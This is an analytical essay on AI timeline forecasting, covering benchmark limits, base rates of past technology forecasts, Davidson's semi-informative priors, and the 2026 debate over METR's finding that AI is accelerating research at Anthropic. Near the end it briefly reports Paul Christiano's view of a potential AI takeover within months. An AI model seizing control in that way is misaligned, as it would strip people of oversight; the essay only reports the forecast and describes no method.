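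AI might do well on tests and badly elsewhere because tasks elsewhere are more novel, or because they lack a clear standard of success. The second explanation fits the episode better, since if novelty were the obstacle, AI should have taken much longer to solve open problems. The second explanation also predicts that AI will struggle with some tasks far more ordinary than a famous conjecture, which it does. It implies that AI could be much better at proving theorems than at deciding which theorems are worth proving, although the evidence on that is still thin.

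The line between checkable and uncheckable work may not be fixed. Researchers can sometimes translate a vague goal into a formal one that can be checked, and a company can train a model on human ratings where no automatic check exists. Both would weaken the distinction over time. METR's grades for evaluation design improved in a single year, which is a small sign that this may already be happening.

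### What a better milestone would specify

A benchmark threshold is a reasonable guide to when AI will manage other tasks with clear answers, especially if one success among many attempts is enough. Success rates on a random sample of an employer's own tasks are much better evidence than a benchmark threshold of whether that employer can hand over a category of work. Forecasts of automated AI research also need evidence about judgment, because a laboratory that runs experiments ten times as fast gains little if it picks the wrong ones.

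Forecasters who do use benchmarks can choose an index of many tests, which is harder to game than a single test, but the list of tests has to be fixed in advance. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding any information.

The threshold should also allow for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without treating the human completion times as exact. The growth rate changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could actually be as short as 9 hours or as long as 46. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian recommends reading each horizon together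 with plots that show how closely human time matches difficulty for AI, particularly as METR adds longer tasks.

A milestone for useful research work might read as follows: by the end of 2027, AI agents at a named company will complete 80% of the research tasks that its staff assign to them and that would take a person four to eight hours. The resolution criteria would have to cover at least these points:

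- **Sampling.** An outside evaluator draws the tasks at random from everything the staff assigned, and reports each type of task separately, so that easy monitoring jobs can't make up for failures elsewhere.
- **Time.** Staff estimate how long each task would take a person before they see the agent's result.
- **Acceptance.** A task counts only if the person who assigned it would use the result without repairing it.
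- **Cost.** The agents cost no more than the researcher's time. This condition matters, because Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.
- **Impossible tasks.** People attempt a sample of the tasks that the agents failed, and the evaluator removes those that nobody can do.

OpenAI's success rate on tasks of this length was 35% in October, under an easier definition of success. If the log-odds of success kept rising at the same pace as between March and October, the rate would reach 80% around September 2027. But if a fifth of the tasks were impossible and the evaluator left them in, the agents could reach 80% only by completing all the rest.

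## What do base rates say about AI timelines?

The September 2027 projection for OpenAI's agents extrapolates from two measurements from one company. A forecaster can also set recent AI progress aside and ask how often similar things have happened before. That frequency is a base rate, and the group of past cases it comes from is the reference class.

A base rate is a sensible first estimate, but an event can belong to several classes with different base rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Suppose builders in a town finish 40% of kitchens on time, but only 20% of kitchens in old houses, and one builder finishes 70% of his jobs on time. If a couple hire him to redo the kitchen in their old house, they could use any of the three rates to estimate whether he will finish on time. The problem is worse for AGI, because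 every candidate class either has few cases or resembles AGI only loosely.

### How often do long-range technology forecasts come true?

Past technology forecasts are one possible reference class. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of eight experts rated these predictions on a five-point scale. The panel judged about 45% of them accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Widespread business use of computers was among the best-rated predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

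Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90% of the innovations to arrive, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

Two later studies graded forecasts by their timing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the work to population, energy and the economy, using documents published between 1964 and 2000. Both counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could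 be up to three years early or late. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, places superintelligence at the end of 2027. By this rule, that forecast would count as a success if superintelligence arrived between March 2027 and October 2028.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored predictions by a more generous rule. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world in a tested, commercial or experimental form, and they could give partial credit.

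| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Experts rate it "okay" or better on average | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Event falls within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Event falls within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
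| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | Technology exists by the date | 76% |

The last figure is so much higher partly because early arrivals count as successes. If a forecast made in 1996 said a technology would arrive in 2020 and it arrived in 1998, the forecast would be a miss under the 30% rule but a success under Kott and Perconti's. Their rule is closer to the usual AI forecast, that something will happen "by" a date. They also removed qualifiers such as "if research succeeds", which made some forecasts bolder than the forecasters had intended. The list also includes both a prediction that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and one that no ground or air platform would, so at least one had to fail.

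Mullins's 35% is probably too low for a different reason. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that the study treated nearly every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the forecast counted as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

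None of these success rates can be used directly as the probability that an AI forecast will come true. They depend on how bold the forecasters were, and hardly any study had a baseline. One exception, described by Kott and Perconti, covered 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

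### Horizon, method and direction of error

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Mullins found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. But the 30% rule allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a 30-year one, so similar success rates mean the typical error grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

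Political forecasts also became less accurate at longer range, but only slightly over a few years. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment, cited by Open Philanthropy, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead.

Forecasts based on quantitative trends did best in both timing studies. In Mullins's data they succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, which makes the comparison less informative. Results also varied widely within the same method. Two documents that used quantitative trends had success rates of 68% and 20%. Fye and colleagues report that expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something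 would happen, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when.

Expertise may do little to improve forecast accuracy. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that specialists' predictions were no more accurate in their own fields. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to trust a date for an AI capability more than a date for its economic consequences.

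Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, and so did Mullins. This is surprising given the record of early AI forecasts. These data therefore don't support a general rule of adding a few years to every technology forecast. However, an event that still hasn't happened has no arrival date to compare with the forecast, and leaving such events out hides some of the most overoptimistic forecasts.

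In all the technology studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with under half of their predictions in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright suggested that the computing predictions did well because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. If so, the high success rate should carry over to AI forecasts that extend a measured trend, but not to those that depend on an unproven idea.

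### How the error in a trend grows

Even a steady trend becomes harder to forecast further ahead, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity, such as a price or a time horizon, rises or falls by a fixed amount each year plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If a forecaster estimates the yearly change from m years of data, the variance of her error after τ years is

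σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the noise that accumulates after the forecast. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of years she looks ahead. With a short record, the second term soon becomes the larger one.

This example uses a time horizon that doubles three times a year, a trend measured over three years, and an invented figure of one doubling for yearly noise. The table gives one standard deviation of error, so about a third of outcomes would fall outside that range.

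| Years ahead | Error in the time horizon | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 doublings | 5 months |
| 3 | 2.4 doublings | 10 months |
| 10 | 6.6 doublings | 26 months |

The error in the date grows fivefold, but as a share of the forecast's length it falls from 38% to 22%. This is compatible with the similar success rates Mullins found for forecasts of different lengths. The formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes, but time horizons have been doubling faster in recent years. A forecaster should therefore allow for more error than the formula gives.

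### A prior that ignores AI's achievements

No trend measures AGI directly, so Tom Davidson tried to estimate its probability from base rates alone in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns how much time, research and computing power have gone into AI, and whether AGI exists, but nothing else about what AI can do.

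The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson rejects this for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. It also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. He therefore chooses the chance of success in the first trial, f, separately. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

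1 / (n + 1/f)

and the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (n + 1/f − 1 + k)

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since 1956. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and f, the probability assigned to the first year, is 1/300, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. For the ten years to the end of 2036, it is 10/379, or 2.6%. Laplace's rule, which sets f at 1/2, gives 10/81, or 12%, for the same ten years.

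In the first case, seventy years of failure have lowered the estimated chance of AGI within ten years by less than a fifth from the 3.2% that the same formula gave in 1956. The failures should change the estimate of someone who expected AGI to be easy much more than that of someone who always expected it to be hard. This is why Davidson thinks that "we've tried for ages" can justify doubt about very short timelines but can't by itself justify a tiny probability.

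His choice of f rests on four reference classes. The table applies his estimates to the ten years from the end of 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% |
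| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. He listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. That alone would imply an f of 1/76, but he lowered the estimate because the list contains only successes. He set the limit for the second class by checking his own method. If ten transformative technologies were under way and each had a high chance of success, the world should expect several of them every decade, but he expected fewer than one every 20 years. The third class has perhaps two members in history.

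He had the best data for the fourth class but trusted it least, because he doubted that proving a conjecture resembled building AGI. A rate of 1/170 a year would have implied a 0.6% chance of the Riemann hypothesis being settled in 2026, the year Alpöge proved it with Claude. That rate came from a period when only people were working on such problems, which shows another weakness of base rates.

### Counting research and computing power

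Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a year of research in 2020 should give more chances of success than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore also counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same result as before. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which produces roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as 4.3% growth.

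Faster growth increases the number of both past failures and future chances, but when f is 1/300, the future chances have the larger effect. The 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten count as about 25. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 25/497, or 5%, almost double the figure from counting calendar years.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the amount used for the largest training run. On one set of Davidson's assumptions, each tenfold increase counts as much as about 11 ordinary years of research. He expected three such increases from 2020 to 2036 if the largest run would cost $100 million, and six if it would cost $100 billion. The resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036 were 7% and 13%.

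The table gives his own results for 2036, calculated from 2020. They are higher than a calculation from 2026 would give, mainly because they cover 16 years instead of ten.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson's central estimate initially gives each method 30% of the weight and puts the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from any method that predicted AGI by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. AGI had not arrived by 2025 on his definition, and accounting for that lowers the 2036 estimate to 4.6%.

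The starting year also matters, though its effect can be small. Some people would start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and disregard the earlier failures. With calendar years and f at 1/300, this raises the chance by the end of 2036 only from 2.6% to 3.0%. With Laplace's rule, the chance rises from 12% to 27%.

### Visible progress and the size of the update

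An obvious objection to Davidson's method is that it takes the view of someone isolated since 1956, so it would give the same answer in 2026 however capable AI had become, short of AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness and says that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important they have. In 2021, he thought leaving it out made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Evidence about AI's capabilities now suggests that the estimates are too low.

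He replies that the result is only a starting point, to which a forecaster should add everything she knows about AI. By Bayes' rule, if she starts at 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37, then to reach 50% she must believe that her additional evidence is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The factor is 21 if she starts from Davidson's combined 4.6%, and seven if she starts from Laplace's 12%.

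AI's recent results in mathematics and software surely raise the probability, so 2.6% is too low as an overall estimate. It is much less clear whether they justify a factor of 37. AI could plausibly have proved famous theorems by now even if reliable judgment were still decades away, which would make the proofs weaker evidence. A forecaster also can't multiply in a separate factor for each benchmark, because the scores rise together.

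A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, makes the more basic criticism that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson's reasonable answer is that one can drop the trials and treat the formula as a distribution over the total time needed. This makes f easier to understand, since a value of 1/300 then means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research, but it doesn't make that value easier to justify.

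### Which class should a forecaster use?

Past predictions of AGI give the most discouraging base rate. After the 15 failures in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a 1/17 chance of being right, or about 6%. But those predictions were bound to fail as long as AGI didn't exist, so the record would contain only failures whether AGI was a year away or a century away. The failures are good evidence that people have often been overconfident, but they don't help much in estimating when a prediction will come true.

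The base rate of transformative technologies also suggests long timelines, because there have been so few. Unlike a trend in test scores, this reference class accounts for how much AGI would change. But with perhaps two cases, the estimate depends heavily on how one counts the years before modern science. Giving every year since 5000 BC equal weight yields almost no chance of AGI soon. Davidson avoids this by giving less weight to centuries in which technology barely changed.

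The reference class of continuing trends supports much earlier dates. It has plenty of data and a good record in computing, and it is the best of the three classes for predicting a benchmark score or a time horizon a year or two ahead. But its successes are mostly forecasts of measured quantities. Applying its 80% success rate to AGI assumes that some point on the trend amounts to AGI, which neither the trend nor its past record can establish.

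A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes may combine them. Suppose she gives a quarter of the weight to a trend-based argument that puts AGI by 2036 at 50%, and the rest to base rates that put it at 5%. Her combined estimate is about 16%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the trend. Cutting the base-rate figure to 1% would lower the total only to 13%, while doubling the weight on the trend would raise it to about 28%. Her estimate therefore depends mostly on how much she trusts the inference from the trend to AGI.

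## How strong is the case for decisive milestones in 2027?

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines on November 10, 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development.

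The range matters for scoring. If 2027 ends without TED-AI, a forecaster who said 35% gets a Brier score of 0.12 and one who said 65% gets 0.42.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

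The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was a twofold acceleration, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

This result is based partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

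METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is the most important number in the study for anyone forecasting 2027, but also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

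Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

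A doubling of overall progress is a bigger claim than it may seem, as Cotra explains. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth and training compute stays on trend, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

1 + 1/s

When s is between a half and two thirds, this factor is 2.5 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also stays on trend, labor has to speed up by about the square of that factor. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she ends up at "maybe" 10. A tenfold speedup would be as if every researcher had ten working days for each calendar day, and it is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff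 reported in informal polls.

### Six ways to get a date

Starting from their estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The speedup that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
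| AI's share of Anthropic's research and development tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more to the speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI that improves itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but the six are not independent, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of the year. That result agrees with the third row because both use the same data. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress without faster growth in computing power, which is one of the main points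 in dispute.

Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the second method's date too early. But the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if progress compounds. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

### A surprise for the model

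Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. If a forecasting question about the speedup had resolved yes, that forecast would have a log score below −3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad gold medal.

A surprise of that size should reduce anyone's trust in the model. Suppose she had given the model a 90% chance of being roughly right, and a 10% chance to a rival model in which such a speedup had a 30% chance. If she accepts the 1.7, her confidence in the original model should fall from 90% to about 55%.

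She could also doubt the 1.7 figure, since nobody observed it directly and METR's range includes much smaller values. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be only about 1.2 for an overall speedup of 1.3, and 2.4 for a speedup of 3. Someone who trusted the August model should have moved only part of the way toward METR's central estimate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, was in a similar position.

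The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues kept the same model, even though the latest evidence had been unlikely under it, and discarded every simulation without a 1.7-fold speedup in November. The remaining simulations are the unusual ones in which AI had advanced very fast. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the finding of Kinniment and colleagues that none of the AI-designed evaluations they tested was useful. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the remaining simulations.

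Filtering can correct the model's settings but not its structure. The project has looked into what went wrong without reaching strong conclusions, so its simple extrapolations currently deserve more weight than the filtered model.

### Was it AI or experiment compute?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments.

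He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before. AI must then have multiplied research labor by 5.3 if experiment compute stayed on trend, by 3 if compute was twice its trend level, or by 2.5 if the company raised compute in proportion to labor. Diminishing returns would raise all three figures. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. Dividing METR's 80% between labor and compute in the ratio of their exponents gives a similar figure, 44% for AI.

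This is a good objection, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw internal data on computing power and still guessed 80%, though the redactions make it impossible to tell how it treated experiments. The meaning of "due to AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for that part too.

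The cause of Anthropic's current pace makes little difference to a straight-line extrapolation, but it matters a great deal for whether progress will accelerate further. A company that speeds up by doubling its experiment compute has to keep buying more to accelerate again. If better AI supplies the extra labor, each improvement helps produce the next one.

### Twelve times faster, or 1.3?

Tadepalli also challenges the reported 12-fold speedup. It comes from a survey that Anthropic staff answered with emoji reactions in the company's Slack, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

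Tadepalli works out what even a sevenfold speedup would imply in Greenblatt's model. Anthropic should be willing to lose either 91% of its experiment compute or 98% of its researchers before giving up its best AI. The figure for researchers is so high because people get in each other's way, so working seven times as fast is worth far more than having seven times as many people. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

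When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use current frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labor speedup of about 1.3 times, which in the same model raises the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%.

The OpenAI question leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already provided, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speedup is about 2. Anthropic's internal models may also help its staff more than OpenAI's do. But a factor of 2 is still far from 7 or 12, and a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than a Slack poll.

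Even if one rejects the polls, Anthropic's index still shows an acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides AI's effect on its own progress into three stages: better AI adds research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress has sped up, he argues, at least one stage must be stronger than he thought, unless inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Tadepalli attributes the acceleration to this faster growth in inputs, so the two largely agree that the missing figure for input growth would settle the matter.

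Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which he had considered out of the race because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models. Its new Gemini models have caught up on many benchmarks, yet Google's own figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If a company can catch up without a large speedup from AI, the speedup may not yet determine which company leads. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

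### From automated research to everything else

Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it won't qualify as TED-AI until it also beats top experts in law, medicine and every other kind of cognitive work. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines expect a delay here, because AI companies would still have to collect data in fields outside AI research. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so we can't use its findings to estimate how long this step would take.

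The usual reply is that superhuman AI researchers would soon find ways around such obstacles. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI. Davidson is less sure. He thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view, in which extra labor barely helps without more compute. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and some new algorithms may work only at scales nobody can yet afford. He updated strongly toward automated AI research arriving soon, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that.

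The two steps can be separated:

P(TED-AI before 2028) = P(SAR before 2028) × P(TED-AI before 2028, given SAR before 2028)

Suppose an SAR has to come before TED-AI. A forecaster who gives 70% to an SAR by the end of 2027 and 50% to TED-AI by the same date must then give a 71% chance that TED-AI follows the SAR in time, even though an SAR that arrived in September would leave less than four months. Someone who agrees about the SAR but gives TED-AI only a 20% chance of following in time ends up at 14% for TED-AI. METR's report gives the second forecaster almost no reason to change the 20%.

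Tadepalli also complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". Some reacted to METR's report by posting that they felt physically ill. A forecaster who moves her date earlier after a report of rapid acceleration should move it later after a survey that suggests the acceleration is small. Mowshowitz offers a more charitable explanation. He thinks people should have believed the companies' statements months ago and are now catching up. This could justify a large shift in November, but not refusing to move back when the evidence points the other way.

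### Definitions and pace

Other current forecasts seem to differ from the AI Futures Project's by decades.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
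| Metaculus users | 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |

The LEAP medians are conditional on the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the chance by 2039 to 20% and moves the unconditional median to about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

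Some of the gap comes from definitions. An SAR needs to be good only at AI research, and it can exist in secret. LEAP's AGI must be on sale and outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill but doesn't have to be on sale. If a company built TED-AI in December 2027, LEAP's panel might not recognize AGI until a year or several years later. That delay can't explain a difference of more than 20 years, so most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will progress. Part of the disagreement may also come from outdated forecasts, since LEAP and Metaculus collected theirs before METR's report.

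A LEAP question about time horizons avoids the problem of definitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The same panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which followed the old seven-month doubling time. Growth at that rate would reach eight hours around September 2027, so the experts either expected growth to slow considerably or gave inconsistent forecasts.

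Forecasts on Metaculus are similarly puzzling. Users' median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, their median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. This may be partly because medians don't strictly add and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but the dates are still a poor basis for fine comparisons.

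Two other prominent views don't fit in the table. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who took part in the olympiad bet, sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. But a takeover is an event rather than a level of ability like an SAR, and "potential" could mean 5% or 50%. The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" gives a year but no definition, so it could be consistent with almost any row.

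Mowshowitz, by contrast, forecasts the same milestone as Lifland and colleagues, and their estimates differ only modestly. On the public evidence, Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% is easier to defend. The simple methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, they depend heavily on one company, and a delay of a few months would push many of those dates into 2028. But the evidence is too strong to dismiss an SAR in 2027 as a remote possibility. A 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is much harder to support, because it requires a second step for which METR's study provides little evidence.

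### What to look for in 2027

Several observations during the year should favor one side or the other.

- **The pace of Anthropic's index.** A rise from twice the historical rate to three or four times would support compounding. A steady factor of two would support only the straight-line methods, and a fall toward 1.3 would suggest a temporary jump.
- **Experiment compute.** If Anthropic or METR discloses that it stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative fails. If it grew several-fold, AI deserves less of the credit.
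- **What researchers would give up.** Anthropic could ask its staff OpenAI's question, with no AI at all as the alternative. In Greenblatt's model, answers near 90% of compute would fit a sevenfold speedup, and answers near 30% would fit a speedup of 1.3.
- **Rival companies.** If Anthropic benefits far more from AI than its rivals do, it should pull away from them. If Google keeps up with much less automation, the benefit is probably smaller than METR thinks.
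- **Work outside AI research.** Models that run most AI research but still lag behind experts in other professions would support Tadepalli's view of TED-AI. Rapid gains in fields where companies have little training data would count against it.
- **Eight-hour tasks.** An 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2027 would show that LEAP's experts were too slow about software, though not necessarily about AGI.

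An SAR could also arrive without the public knowing, so the lack of an announcement by December 31, 2027, won't be enough to show that the forecast was wrong. Someone with access would have to report whether a company would rather keep its AI than the best human researchers.

A deliberate slowdown could make the forecasts impossible to score. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies delay a few models by two months, people may disagree about whether that was a substantial slowdown or just an excuse for a missed forecast. The AI Futures Project could avoid this dispute by stating now how long a delay would cancel its forecast.
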